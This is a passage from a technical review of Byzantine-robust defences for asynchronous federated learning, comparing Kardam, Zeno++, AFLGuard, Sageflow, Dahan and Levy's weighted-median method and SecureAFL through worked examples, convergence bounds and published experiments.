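Suppose a Byzantine client computes honest gradients but reverses the sign of each one before sending it. Its own quotient stays the same:

$$\frac{\lVert (-g_i) - (-g_i')\rVert}{\lVert w-w'\rVert} = \frac{\lVert g_i - g_i'\rVert}{\lVert w-w'\rVert}$$

As exactly defined, Kardam compares the arriving gradient with the last one applied, which the attacker has not reversed. This gives more protection than a filter that used only clients' own quotients, which would never detect this attack. Fang and colleagues describe Kardam roughly as that weaker filter, one that keeps a quotient for each client and accepts updates from those below the median.

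The loss is again $\tfrac12 w^2$, with a step size of 0.1 and no noise. The server has just applied an honest gradient of 1.0, which moved $w$ from 1.0 to 0.9. Since the gradient equals $w$, every client's own quotient is 1, and so is the threshold.

| Arriving update | Value | Quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and fresh | 0.9 | 1 | Accept |
| Honest, five steps late | 1.52 | 5.2 | Reject |
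| Reversed and fresh | −0.9 | 19 | Reject |

Kardam rejects both the reversed update and the late honest one. The outcome depends on which gradient came last. If a reversed gradient of −1.0 had passed and moved $w$ from 1.0 to 1.1, the next reversed gradient (−1.1) would have a quotient of 1 and pass, while an honest 1.1 would have a quotient of 21 and fail. The frequency filter would stop the attackers after at most $b$ such steps in a row, but honest updates would still fail the first test.

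Damaskinos and colleagues tested an attack in which three of ten clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10, and Kardam rejected all of these gradients. Multiplying by −10 makes a client's own quotient ten times larger, so even a filter based only on own quotients would probably catch the attack. The result therefore doesn't show how well Kardam handles plain sign reversal.

### Kardam's rejection of honest updates

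Rejecting every Byzantine update is useful only if enough honest ones pass. With ten honest clients and $b$ set to 3, Damaskinos and colleagues found that Kardam dropped 27.9% or 19.6% of the gradients, depending on the damping function. They don't report what share of honest gradients Kardam dropped during the attack.

In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, Yang and Li measured how often Kardam rejected honest and Byzantine gradients under the −10 attack, with 3 Byzantine clients out of 30. It rejected about the same proportion of each. They think this is why Kardam failed under this attack at every value of $b$ they tried. If both groups lose the same proportion, one tenth of the remaining updates are still Byzantine. The average accepted update is then about $0.9g - 0.1\times 10g = -0.1g$, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

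Xie and colleagues found that Kardam rejected all Byzantine gradients but also nearly 99% of honest ones, and did worse than training on the server's small dataset alone. However, four or eight of their ten clients were Byzantine, which exceeds Kardam's limit of one third. Yang and Li's result is stronger evidence against Kardam because three of their thirty clients were Byzantine, well within that limit.

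The cause may be that the two quotients compare models a different number of steps apart. With ten equally fast clients, about ten server steps separate a client's successive gradients, but only one step separates the models in the quotient for an arriving update. Suppose each step moves the model by 0.1 in the same direction, and noise makes two honest gradients differ by 0.5. A client's own quotient is then $0.5/1.0=0.5$, while the quotient for its arriving update is $0.5/0.1=5$. The threshold comes from clients' own quotients, so most honest updates would fail. Damaskinos and colleagues reported much lower rejection rates, which don't fit this explanation unless their implementation differed from the definition or noise was small in their tests.

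In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise a wider objection to defences that compare model parameters or expect a client's updates to be consistent over time. Differences in clients' data and devices disturb both comparisons even when every client is honest.

### Zeno++: does the update reduce the server's loss?

In Zeno++, the server keeps a validation dataset and tests whether an update would lower the loss $f_s$ on it. The original score for an update $g$ is the estimated fall in loss minus a penalty for length:

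$$f_s(w) - f_s(w-\eta g) - \kappa\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Evaluating the loss twice for every arrival is expensive, so Xie and colleagues replace the fall in loss by its first-order approximation, $\eta\langle v,g\rangle$, where $v$ is the gradient of $f_s$. The server first rescales $g$ to the length of $v$, which removes any advantage from sending a huge vector. It then applies the rescaled update if

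$$\eta\langle v,g\rangle - \kappa\lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\eta\epsilon$$

Since $g$ and $v$ now have equal length, this is a test of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g,v) \ge \frac{\kappa}{\eta} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Xie and colleagues used $\eta=0.1$, $\kappa=0.002$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ in their experiments. When $v$ has length 1, the required cosine is −0.08, so an update can point up to about 95 degrees away from $v$. When $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the required cosine is below −1 and every update passes, even one pointing in the opposite direction to $v$. Rescaling limits the damage, because a short $v$ also makes every accepted update short. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero would prevent both cases but would reject more honest updates.

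The Zeno++ experiments used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, identically distributed data and 2,500 validation images (5% of the training set). The attackers multiplied their gradients by −10. With four attackers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous training without an attack. With eight, it was slower still but made reasonable progress, while plain asynchronous training and Kardam failed. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients.

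The convergence theorem is less convincing. It assumes that gradients have length at most $G$, that $\lVert v\rVert$ never falls below some $v_{\min}>0$, and that the expected squared difference between the server's gradient and the true one is at most $\nu^2$. The server's gradient may be up to $k$ steps old. For any $\alpha$ with $\kappa\ge\alpha\sqrt{\eta}\,G^2/v_{\min}^2$, the average squared gradient over $T$ accepted updates is at most

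$$\frac{F}{\alpha\sqrt{\eta}\,T} + \frac{\sqrt{\eta}}{\alpha}\,O(k^2G^2+\nu^2+\epsilon)$$

where $F$ is again the initial loss gap. Xie and colleagues set $\eta=1/(LT)$ and conclude that this falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. But then the test would eventually reject everything. Even a perfect update, $g=v$, passes only if $\kappa\le\eta(1+\epsilon/\lVert v\rVert^2)$. Combined with the theorem's lower limit on $\kappa$, this means that $\alpha$ has to shrink at least as fast as $\sqrt{\eta}$. The second term then never falls below order $G^2$, which the theorem already assumes as a limit on the squared gradient. The case for Zeno++ therefore rests on the experiments.

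### AFLGuard: how far is the update from the server's?

AFLGuard tests direction and length together. The server computes its own update $g_s$ on a small trusted dataset and accepts a client's update $g_i$ only if

$$\lVert g_i - g_s\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert g_s\rVert$$

The operator chooses the threshold $\lambda$. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset. The server applies accepted updates without rescaling them.

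Suppose $g_s=(1,0)$. The table shows the test's results for four updates at a strict threshold of 0.9 and at a threshold of 1.5. The last column shows the results of Zeno++'s test with the settings from its experiments.

| Update | Distance from $g_s$ | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1.5 | Cosine | Zeno++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3), ordinary honest client | 0.36 | Accept | Accept | 0.94 | Accept |
| (−1, 0), reversed reference | 2 | Reject | Reject | −1 | Reject |
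| (0, 1), honest client with different data | 1.41 | Reject | Accept | 0 | Accept |
| (−0.5, 0), half the reversed reference | 1.5 | Reject | Accept | −1 | Reject |

$\lambda$ must be at least 1.41 for the test to accept the honest client with different data. But with any $\lambda$ above 1, the test also accepts short updates that point directly away from the reference, the longest of which is $-(\lambda-1)g_s$.

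This limits how many Byzantine updates AFLGuard can tolerate. Suppose that honest updates equal $g_s$, a share $p$ of all updates is Byzantine, and the attacker knows $g_s$ and always sends $-(\lambda-1)g_s$. The average accepted update is then

$$(1-p)\,g_s - p(\lambda-1)\,g_s = (1-\lambda p)\,g_s$$

Training goes backwards once $p$ exceeds $1/\lambda$, which is 67% for $\lambda=1.5$ and 56% for $\lambda=1.8$. Flooding can push $p$ above both thresholds. In Otsuka and colleagues' simulation, it raised $p$ to 94%.

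Fang and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any number of malicious clients, but it doesn't apply to these thresholds. For a strongly convex loss with constant $\mu$, identical client data and a fresh server update, they show that, with high probability,

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert \le (1-q)^t\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert + \frac{4\eta\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{q}$$

Here $w^*$ is the best model, and $\Gamma$ falls with the square root of the number of trusted examples. The bound is useful only if $q$ is positive, which by the formula for $q$ requires $\lambda<\mu/L$. Since $\mu/L$ is never more than 1, $\lambda$ must be below 1. The test then accepts only updates that point broadly the same way as the reference, so it makes sense that the number of attackers no longer matters. But it also rejects the update (0, 1), and Fang and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.5$ gave a high error on MNIST because the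 server rejected too many honest updates.

The theorem also needs far more trusted data than the experiments used. Fang and colleagues give all the constants for one experiment, a linear regression with 100 parameters. With those constants, $q$ can be positive only if there are at least about 190,000 trusted examples. The experiment used 100 trusted examples, and the clients together had 8,000.

AFLGuard nevertheless performed much better than the other methods in experiments. A fifth of the clients were malicious, clients had non-identical data, and the server held 100 trusted examples, half of them from a single class. HAR contains motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 people, and the colorectal dataset contains tissue images from cancer patients. Each cell of the table gives the error rate in percent, first without an attack and then under an adaptive attack designed against AFLGuard.

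| Dataset | No defence | Kardam | BASGD | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 / 91 | 12 / 91 | 19 / 90 | 8 / 10 | 6 / 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 / 90 | 29 / 90 | 24 / 90 | 26 / 29 | 17 / 21 |
| HAR | 5 / 93 | 6 / 52 | 7 / 90 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| Colorectal images | 21 / 88 | 28 / 88 | 29 / 88 | 31 / 64 | 22 / 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 / 90 | 29 / 90 | 47 / 90 | 41 / 82 | 26 / 36 |

AFLGuard loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. On MNIST, it kept the error close to the attack-free level with 45% malicious clients. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the average accepted update at $\lambda=1.5$ and $p=0.45$ still points in the right direction, at a third of its normal length. Fang and colleagues drew client delays at random and didn't let attackers report more often than honest clients, so they never tested a Byzantine share above $1/\lambda$.

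### How old can the server's reference be?

The server can reuse a reference for several arrivals. Xie et al. and Fang et al. both refreshed it every ten steps by default. With batches of 128 images, the Zeno++ server then computes 12.8 example gradients per step on average, compared with 128 for each client update. Xie et al. suggest refreshing the reference about once every $n$ steps, so that each client reports about once between refreshes.

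By the drift bound, a reference that is $k$ steps old can differ from a fresh one by up to $L\eta kG$. In the earlier example where noise carried $w$ past the minimum, the gradient was 0.5 ten steps ago and is −0.1 now. If the reference is still 0.5, Zeno++ rejects a fresh honest update of −0.1 because the signs are opposite. AFLGuard with $\lambda=1.5$ accepts the update because its distance from the reference, 0.6, is below the limit of 0.75, but it would also accept any other update between −0.25 and 1.25.

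Fang and colleagues tested references up to 200 steps old on MNIST. AFLGuard's error stayed close to that of attack-free training at every age, while Zeno++ withstood the adaptive attack only when references were at most 80 steps old. Training lasted 2,000 steps, so at the greatest age the server computed only about ten references. Neither method limits how late clients may be, but a very late honest update is more likely to fail the test. AFLGuard's error barely changed when the maximum client delay rose from 5 to 50. Kardam's error under random-noise updates rose from 14% to 39% when the maximum delay increased from 5 to 10.

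### Sageflow: entropy and loss

Instead of comparing gradients, the server can run each client's model on its own data and look at the predictions. Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Sageflow*, use two measures. The first is entropy, which is low when a model is confident and high when it spreads its probability evenly over the classes. If $P_q(x)$ is the probability that a client's model gives class $q$ for input $x$, its entropy is the average over the server's examples of

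$$-\sum_q P_q(x)\log P_q(x)$$

The server rejects models whose entropy is above a fixed threshold. It weights each remaining model by the size of its client's dataset divided by a power of the model's average loss on the server's data. If two clients have equally large datasets and their models have losses of 0.5 and 5, the second model gets a tenth of the first one's weight when the power is 1, and a hundredth when it is 2.

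Entropy and loss detect different attacks. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, models from clients that sent reversed updates predicted almost at random, so entropy separated them from honest clients' models but loss didn't. Models trained on wrong labels were as confident as honest clients' models but had much higher losses. An attacker can try to keep both measures normal, as PoiSAFL does.

The loss weighting may also reduce the influence of an honest client whose data cover only a few classes. Park and colleagues found that such a client's model is confident enough to pass the entropy test. But it may do badly on the server's examples of the other classes.

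Sageflow is semi-asynchronous. Its server updates the global model at fixed deadlines. It groups the models it has received by the version they started from, combines each group, and averages the results, giving older groups less weight. A fully asynchronous server could still apply Sageflow's entropy test to each model on arrival, but it would have to run every model on all its test examples. AFLGuard computes only one server gradient every ten steps and one distance per update.

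### Updates that agree with the reference and still do harm

The server can also adjust how much it trusts an update instead of only accepting or rejecting it. AsyncDefender, a defence that Gao and colleagues cite, adapts trust in this way. One such rule multiplies each update by its cosine similarity to a reference and ignores updates with a negative cosine. With the reference (1, 0), the honest update (0.8, 0.3) gets a weight of 0.94, while the reversed reference (-1, 0) and the honest update (0, 1) both get zero.

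An attacker can exploit this by sending an update that mostly agrees with the reference. The update (1, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.89, so the server applies it almost in full. Its first entry helps training, but the second moves the model 0.45 in a direction the attacker chose. If the attacker repeats this and honest updates don't counteract it, the model keeps moving that way. Zeno++ and AFLGuard accept the same update.

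Backdoors can work like this because the server's clean data contain no images with the attacker's trigger and so give no gradient against it. In Fang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a backdoor succeeded on 95% of triggered images under Zeno++ when the trusted data had the same class mix as the clients' data, but on only 6% when half of the trusted examples came from one class. AFLGuard kept the rate at 1% in both cases, possibly because the attackers had enlarged their updates, which increases the distance but doesn't change the cosine. A backdoor update of normal length would be a harder test for AFLGuard.

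### Can the server get suitable data?

Using trusted data partly reintroduces the central data collection that federated learning was meant to avoid. Cox and colleagues say an advantage of Catalyst is that the server needs no dataset. Xie and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could supply the data, or that a group of trusted clients could upload some of theirs with added noise. Uploading data would reduce those clients' privacy, and the noise could make the reference less accurate. Park and colleagues point to public collections such as anonymised medical data.

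The server's trusted dataset can be far too small to train a good model and still large enough to check the direction of an update. Fang and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough for this check on MNIST. Training on their 100 trusted images alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 6% when the server used them to filter client updates. Xie and colleagues' 2,500 images were also too few to train a good model. Park and colleagues needed 1% to 2% of the whole dataset for Sageflow, about as much as one client holds.

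Making the trusted examples representative is harder than collecting enough of them. Fang and colleagues varied how representative the examples were by drawing a growing share of them from a single class. The table gives error rates in percent under the adaptive attack, first for Zeno++ and then for AFLGuard.

| Dataset | Same class mix as clients | 80% from one class | All from one class |
|---|---|---|---|
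| MNIST | 7 / 6 | 88 / 10 | 90 / 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26 / 19 | 72 / 22 | 90 / 25 |
| HAR | 7 / 5 | 14 / 9 | 55 / 54 |
| Colorectal images | 44 / 29 | 77 / 51 | 88 / 62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77 / 32 | 90 / 36 | 90 / 39 |

Zeno++ needs representative data at the server. When the server's MNIST examples came from only one class, Zeno++ had an error of 88% even without an attack, because the server's gradient no longer pointed the same way as those of honest clients. AFLGuard tolerated unrepresentative server data well on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much less well on HAR and the colorectal images. These last two datasets are closer to real uses of federated learning, since HAR comes from people's own phones and the colorectal images are medical.

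Fang and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ using a separate validation set of 200 examples, twice the size of the trusted dataset, with the same distribution as the clients' combined data. An operator whose only clean data are unrepresentative couldn't choose $\lambda$ that way. If $\lambda$ is too low, the server rejects honest updates, and if it is too high, the server accepts harmful ones. On MNIST, the adaptive attack caused a large error at $\lambda=5$.

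In these tests, the server's data also differs from the clients' only in its mix of classes, since the trusted images come from the same collection. Real server data might come from a different hospital's scanner, or from employees who write differently from the public. In the earlier example, only slow clients held four of the ten classes. If the server's data lacked those classes too, the slow clients' updates would differ from the reference because of both their data and their age, and a strict threshold would remove the only source of those classes.

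## Aggregating over the last known update of every client

A server can store the latest update from each client and apply a robust rule to all the stored updates whenever a new one arrives. It then has up to $n$ vectors to compare, needs no data of its own, and doesn't have to wait for a buffer to fill. Each client supplies only one of the vectors, however often it reports. But most stored updates are old, and each keeps ageing until its client reports again.

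In the timetable with clients A, B and C, the server makes its sixth step when C's first update arrives. The server also holds an update that A computed on $w_4$ and one that B computed on $w_0$. B's update was two steps late on arrival and is now five steps late.

Reusing old updates can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose five honest clients share the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, the step size is 0.1, and three of the clients last reported when $w$ was 1.0. As long as only the other two report, the median of the five stored gradients stays at 1.0, and every arrival lowers $w$ by 0.1. After ten arrivals $w$ reaches its optimum of zero, but it keeps falling and is at −0.5 after 15.

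Dahan and Levy reduce this problem by having clients compute gradients on a slowly moving average of past models. In SecureAFL, Gao and colleagues instead estimate what each absent client would send if it trained on the current model.

### A median weighted by the number of updates

In Dahan and Levy's method, the server weights each client by $s_i$, the number of updates it has received from that client. To find the weighted median of a set of numbers, the server sorts them and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest number. The median is the number at which the running total first exceeds half of the total weight. If the running total is exactly half at some number, the median is the average of that number and the next. For vectors, the server takes the weighted median of each entry separately. The weighted geometric median is the point $y$ that minimises $\sum_i s_i\lVert y-g_i\rVert$.

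Suppose four clients have sent 100 updates in total, and their latest values are as follows.

| Client | Updates sent | Latest value, A and B Byzantine | Latest value, C Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | −5 | 0.9 |
| B | 15 | −5 | 1.1 |
| C | 60 | 1.0 | −5 |
| D | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Plain median | | −2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted median | | 1.0 | −5 |

When A and B are Byzantine, they are half of the clients but sent only 30% of the updates. The running total of the weights is 30 after their two values and 90 after C's, so the weighted median is 1.0. The plain median is the average of −5 and 1.0. When C is Byzantine, the plain median can tolerate it because C is only one client in four, but C has 60% of the weight and determines the weighted median alone.

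The weights also keep their effect after a client disconnects. If C is honest and disconnects, its last value still determines the weighted median until the other three clients have sent a total of at least 20 more updates. Until then, training would rely on a single, increasingly stale gradient.

### Trimming around the median

With weights, the guarantee for a robust rule becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g-\bar g\rVert^2 \le c_\lambda\,\rho^2$$

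Here $\bar g$ is the average of the honest updates weighted by $s_i$, and $\lambda$ is an upper bound on the Byzantine share of the total weight. The spread $\rho^2$ is the weighted average of the honest updates' expected squared distances from $\bar g$. Dahan and Levy prove this for both the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, with $c_\lambda = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$.

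This constant is 1 even when $\lambda=0$, because a median differs from the average when all clients are honest. Dahan and Levy therefore add a trimming step, a weighted version of one they had designed for synchronous training:

1. The server computes the weighted median or geometric median and uses it as a centre.
2. It sorts the updates by their distance from the centre.
3. It keeps the nearest updates until they hold a share $1-\lambda$ of the total weight, counting only part of the last update's weight if necessary.
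4. It returns the weighted average of what it kept.

In the example with A and B Byzantine, the centre is 1.0. With $\lambda=0.3$, the server keeps only the updates from C and D and returns $(60\times1.0+10\times1.4)/70\approx1.06$, the weighted average of the honest updates. If the operator underestimates the Byzantine share and sets $\lambda=0.2$, the server must keep a weight of 80, so ten units of weight come from the value −5 and the result falls to 0.3. Computing the medians doesn't require an estimate of $\lambda$.

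The proven constants are much less favourable to trimming than this example. The table uses the full expression from the proof, $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$, where $c_\lambda$ is the constant for the median used as the centre. Dahan and Levy's summary of the constants leaves out the factor of 60.

| Byzantine share of weight | Median alone | Median with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 13.6 |
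| 0.3 | 3.06 | 73 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 240 |

Trimming has the smaller constant only when the Byzantine share is below about 0.8%. The large values probably come from a loose proof, so they aren't evidence that trimming makes results worse. The proof does establish that the error disappears when there are no Byzantine updates.

### An estimate that improves with every report

An honest client in this method doesn't send a plain gradient. It sends a running estimate $d$, which uses all the data samples it has drawn so far. The method, asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, has a "double momentum" because it averages both models and gradients. When an update arrives, training continues like this:

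1. The server stores the client's estimate, raises the client's count $s_i$ by one, and applies the weighted robust rule to all stored estimates to get $\hat g_t$.
2. It changes its working model to $w_{t+1}=\Pi(w_t-\eta\,t\,\hat g_t)$, where $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted model. The factor $t$ makes later steps larger.
3. It averages all working models so far, giving $w_k$ a weight of $k$, and sends the client an averaged model $x$.
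4. The client draws a new data sample and computes two gradients on it, $g(x)$ for the model it has just received and $g(x')$ for the model it received before. It then updates its estimate:

$$d_{\text{new}} = \frac1s\,g(x) + \left(1-\frac1s\right)\big(d_{\text{old}} + g(x)-g(x')\big)$$

Here $s$ is the number of samples the client has used, including the new one. The second bracket corrects the old estimate of the gradient at $x'$ for the move to $x$. The formula averages this corrected estimate with the new gradient.

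Suppose the true gradient equals the model, and each data sample adds a different amount of noise. The client first receives the model 1.0 and draws a sample with noise 0.4, so its estimate is 1.4. It then receives the model 0.8 and draws a sample with noise −0.2. The new sample's gradient is 0.6 at the new model and 0.8 at the old one, so the new estimate is $\tfrac12\times0.6+\tfrac12(1.4+0.6-0.8)=0.9$. The error is 0.1, the average of the two noise values. A plain average of 1.4 and 0.6 would be 1.0, twice as far from the true value of 0.8, because the 1.4 was computed at the older model. Ordinary momentum has the same problem, as BASGDm showed.

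The correction is exact here because the noise doesn't depend on the model. In general the noise does depend on the model, but the averaged models change less and less, so the error from each correction stays small. An honest client's expected squared error after $s_i$ reports is therefore at most $\tilde\sigma^2/s_i$.

This limit is why Dahan and Levy use the number of updates as the weight. Leaving out staleness and constants, the weighted spread of the estimates from $h$ honest clients is

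$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{\sum_i s_i\cdot\tilde\sigma^2/s_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{h\,\tilde\sigma^2}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Each count cancels, and the spread depends on the total number of honest updates. With equal weights, one slow client could keep the spread large.

### The convergence theorem

With a step size of at most $1/(4LT)$, Dahan and Levy prove that after $T$ steps the expected gap between the loss of the averaged model $x_T$ and the lowest possible loss is at most

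$$O\!\left(\frac{G^*D + LD^2\,\bar\tau_{\max}\sqrt{1+c_\lambda}}{T}+\frac{D\,\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1+c_\lambda n}}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

$D$ is the diameter of the set of permitted models, $G^*$ is the length of the gradient at the best permitted model (zero if that model is a minimum inside the set), and $\bar\tau_{\max}$ is the largest current delay, averaged over all steps. The theorem has these conditions:

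- the loss is smooth and convex, and the set of permitted models is convex and bounded;
- all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution;
- no client's longest delay is more than $R$ times its shortest;
- at every point in training, a share of at most $\lambda<\tfrac12$ of the updates so far came from Byzantine clients;
- delays don't depend on the data samples.

A client that takes longer over long sentences than short ones would break the last condition.

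The ratio $R$ appears in the noise constant, $\tilde\sigma^2=2\sigma^2+32D^2R^2\sigma_L^2$, where $\sigma_L$ measures how quickly the noise in a gradient changes as the model moves. If a flood of updates makes an honest client's delay vary by a factor of ten instead of staying constant, the second term grows a hundredfold. This can happen even while Byzantine updates remain a minority.

Trimming helps by reducing the factor $c_\lambda n$. With 100 honest clients and no attackers, $c_\lambda$ is 1 for the weighted median alone and 0 with trimming, so the noise term is about ten times as large without trimming. By this bound, training without trimming would need about 100 times as many updates to make the noise term equally small.

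Unlike the bounds for Kardam and BASGD, this bound falls to zero with more training, even under attack, because the honest estimates all approach the same gradient and attackers can deviate less and less without being noticed. This requires clients to have identical data. If their data differed, the honest estimates would approach different gradients and their spread would stop shrinking. Counting updates would also make the model fit fast clients' data better. The convexity condition excludes neural networks, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

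### Tests with 9 and 17 clients

Dahan and Levy trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They averaged each result over three random seeds and present the accuracies only as curves. To compare weighted and unweighted rules, they used 17 clients, of which 8 were Byzantine. A client's chance of reporting was proportional to the square of its number, so within its group client 10 reported 100 times as often as client 1. On CIFAR-10, the Byzantine clients either trained on wrong labels and sent a nominal 30% of the updates, or reversed the sign of their updates and sent a nominal 40%. The weighted rules were consistently more accurate.

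This setup favours weighting, because the attackers made up 47% of the clients but a smaller share of the updates. It resembles the column in the first table where A and B are Byzantine. Dahan and Levy report no test in which a few Byzantine clients sent most of the updates, a case that would break their assumption.

In tests with 9 clients, of which 1 or 3 were Byzantine, trimming could improve accuracy under label flipping, sign reversal, LIE and Fall of Empires. In a third comparison, with 4 Byzantine clients out of 9, double momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and plain gradients did worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for using past gradients in general than for using double momentum in particular.

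The attacks were also weaker than labeled. When Otsuka and colleagues reused the published code to test Throttle, they found that setting the Byzantine share to 0.4 makes one in every three arriving updates Byzantine, or 33%. If the code treats a setting of 0.3 the same way, one in every four is Byzantine, or 25%.

In their own MNIST tests, Otsuka and colleagues found that the method reached 94.0% accuracy under Fall of Empires with the weighted geometric median, while the two versions of Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5%. Throttle did better under LIE and flooding. They also ran a least-squares problem with 40 honest clients, replacing the robust rule with a weighted average. After 32,000 gradients, the method's loss was 0.018 above the minimum, compared with 0.0035 for synchronous training and 0.00014 for plain asynchronous training. But they gave each new gradient a fixed weight of 0.25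 instead of $1/s$, so they didn't test the version in the theorem.

### SecureAFL: estimating what absent clients would send

SecureAFL, which Gao and colleagues published in April 2026, combines a filter for the arriving update with a median over all clients. When client $i$ reports, the server does the following:

1. It divides the change between the client's last two updates by the change between the two models behind them. This is the first of Kardam's two quotients.
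2. It adds the quotient to a list of all quotients so far, from every client, and accepts the update if the quotient is no higher than the list's 80th percentile.
3. It estimates what each of the other $n-1$ clients would send from the current model.
4. If it accepted the arriving update, it takes the coordinate-wise median of that update and the $n-1$ estimates. Otherwise, it takes the median of the estimates alone.
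5. It makes one step with the median and sends the new model to client $i$.

If quotients stay at about the same level during training, the filter rejects about a fifth of all updates even when every client is honest. This seems to raise the error only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, the error was 12% with the 80th percentile and 13% with the 40th, which should reject about three in five updates.

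Because the filter uses only clients' own quotients, it can't detect reversed signs, and the median has to deal with that attack.

For the estimates, let $g_k$ be client $k$'s last update and $w_v$ the model it was computed on. The server corrects the old update for how far the model has moved since:

$$\hat g_k = g_k + H_k\,(w_t-w_v)$$

$H_k$ is the client's average Hessian between the two models. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the model's parameters. For a network with 140,000 parameters, it has almost 20 billion entries, and the server cannot compute it without the client's data. SecureAFL therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to approximate the product $H_k(w_t-w_v)$ from a few recent changes in the model and the corresponding changes in the updates. Gao and colleagues store three of each.

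With one parameter, the curvature is the change in gradient divided by the change in model. Suppose a client's true gradient is $w^2$, and the server has received gradients of 1.44 at $w=1.2$ and 1.0 at $w=1.0$. The curvature estimate is $0.44/0.2=2.2$. If the model is now at 0.7, the estimated gradient is $1.0-2.2\times0.3=0.34$. The true gradient is 0.49, so the estimate is much closer than the stored value of 1.0. But noise can undo most of this gain. If it had raised the first gradient to 1.64, the curvature estimate would be 3.2 and the estimated gradient 0.04.

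Gao and colleagues measured the length of the estimation error on Fashion-MNIST as a fraction of the true update's length. It averaged 0.81 in steps 200 to 300 and 0.59 from step 700 onwards. An estimate of zero would have a relative error of 1, so the estimates contain information but are rough. An error of 0.59 means the estimate points within about 36 degrees of the true update.

The curvature estimate may also depend on the server's own estimates of client updates. In the printed definitions, the stored changes in a client's updates are differences between the server's estimates and the client's last real update. With 50 equally frequent clients, about 94% have sent nothing in the last three steps, so the server would calculate their curvature from its earlier estimates.

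### SecureAFL's error bound

For a step size of at most $1/(4L)$, Gao and colleagues bound the average expected squared gradient over $T$ steps by

$$\frac{4F}{\eta T} + 4C\left(\zeta^2+\varepsilon_{\text{est}}^2+\sigma^2+L^2\eta^2\tau_{\max}^2G^2\right)$$

where $F$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one and $C$ is a constant for the median. Fewer than $(n-1)/2$ clients may be Byzantine. The loss need not be convex.

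The first term falls as training goes on. Each of the others has a different cause:

- $\zeta^2$ is the average squared difference between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, which comes from differences in their data.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}^2$ limits the expected squared error of the estimates for honest clients. It depends on how fast the curvature changes and how often clients report.
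- $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise in the one new update.
- $L^2\eta^2\tau_{\max}^2G^2$ is the square of the drift bound $L\eta\tau G$ and covers the age of that update.

If the step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the staleness term falls as $1/T$, but the other three terms in the bracket don't shrink. None of them contains the share of Byzantine clients, so the bound doesn't fall to zero when every client is honest. Even with identical data and perfect estimates, $\sigma^2$ would remain. The theorem therefore bounds the damage from an attack but doesn't show that SecureAFL trains as well as plain asynchronous SGD when there is no attack.

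The theorem assumes that every vector entering the median, including Byzantine ones, has an expected squared length of at most $G^2$, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this. The server clips only the first update, and the filter tests changes instead of lengths, so a client that keeps sending the same huge vector has a quotient of zero and passes. An operator could meet the condition by clipping every update and every estimate.

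The assumed limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is harder to guarantee. Gao and colleagues support it with the falling relative errors, but they measured these errors in ordinary asynchronous training. An attacker that makes honest reports rarer in each server step could increase the error.

### What the estimates inherit from Byzantine clients

The server computes its estimate for a Byzantine client from whatever that client sent before. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates remain adversarial, so the server takes a median instead of an average. If a Byzantine client always sends the same vector, its estimated curvature is zero and the server's estimate is that same vector at every step. The client can then stop reporting, and the server will still include its vector in each median. BASGD, by contrast, empties its buffers after each step, so an attacker that stops reporting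 loses its influence.

False histories can also inflate the server's estimates. If a client sends 1.0 for the model 1.0 and then 3.0 for the model 0.9, its estimated curvature is −20. When the model reaches 0.5, the server's estimate for this client is 11, though the client never sent anything above 3.0. The filter would probably reject the second update because its quotient is 20, and the median would limit the damage if it didn't.

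Gao and colleagues removed one part of SecureAFL at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives error rates in percent on Fashion-MNIST, with 10 of 50 clients malicious in the attacked runs.

| Version | No attack | Min-Max | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Average instead of median | 12 | 35 | 35 |
| No estimates, accepted updates applied alone | 17 | 87 | 90 |
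| No filter | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| Median of estimates only | 41 | 45 | 63 |

Removing the filter raises the error from 15% to 90%, which is more than one would expect from the written algorithm. The algorithm bases each estimate on the last update a client sent. If that includes rejected updates, the filter keeps a rejected update out of only one median, and the update still affects later estimates. Removing the filter would then change only one of 50 inputs at each step, which could hardly cause such a large increase in error. The code probably leaves rejected updates out of the history altogether. That would explain the protection, but if the filter kept rejecting an honest client, that client's estimate would rely on an increasingly old update.

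### Flooding and extra accounts

If five of 25 clients are Byzantine, they supply five of the 25 values in SecureAFL's median, no matter how often they report. In Dahan and Levy's method, their weight grows with every report, and they control the weighted median once they have sent more than half of all updates.

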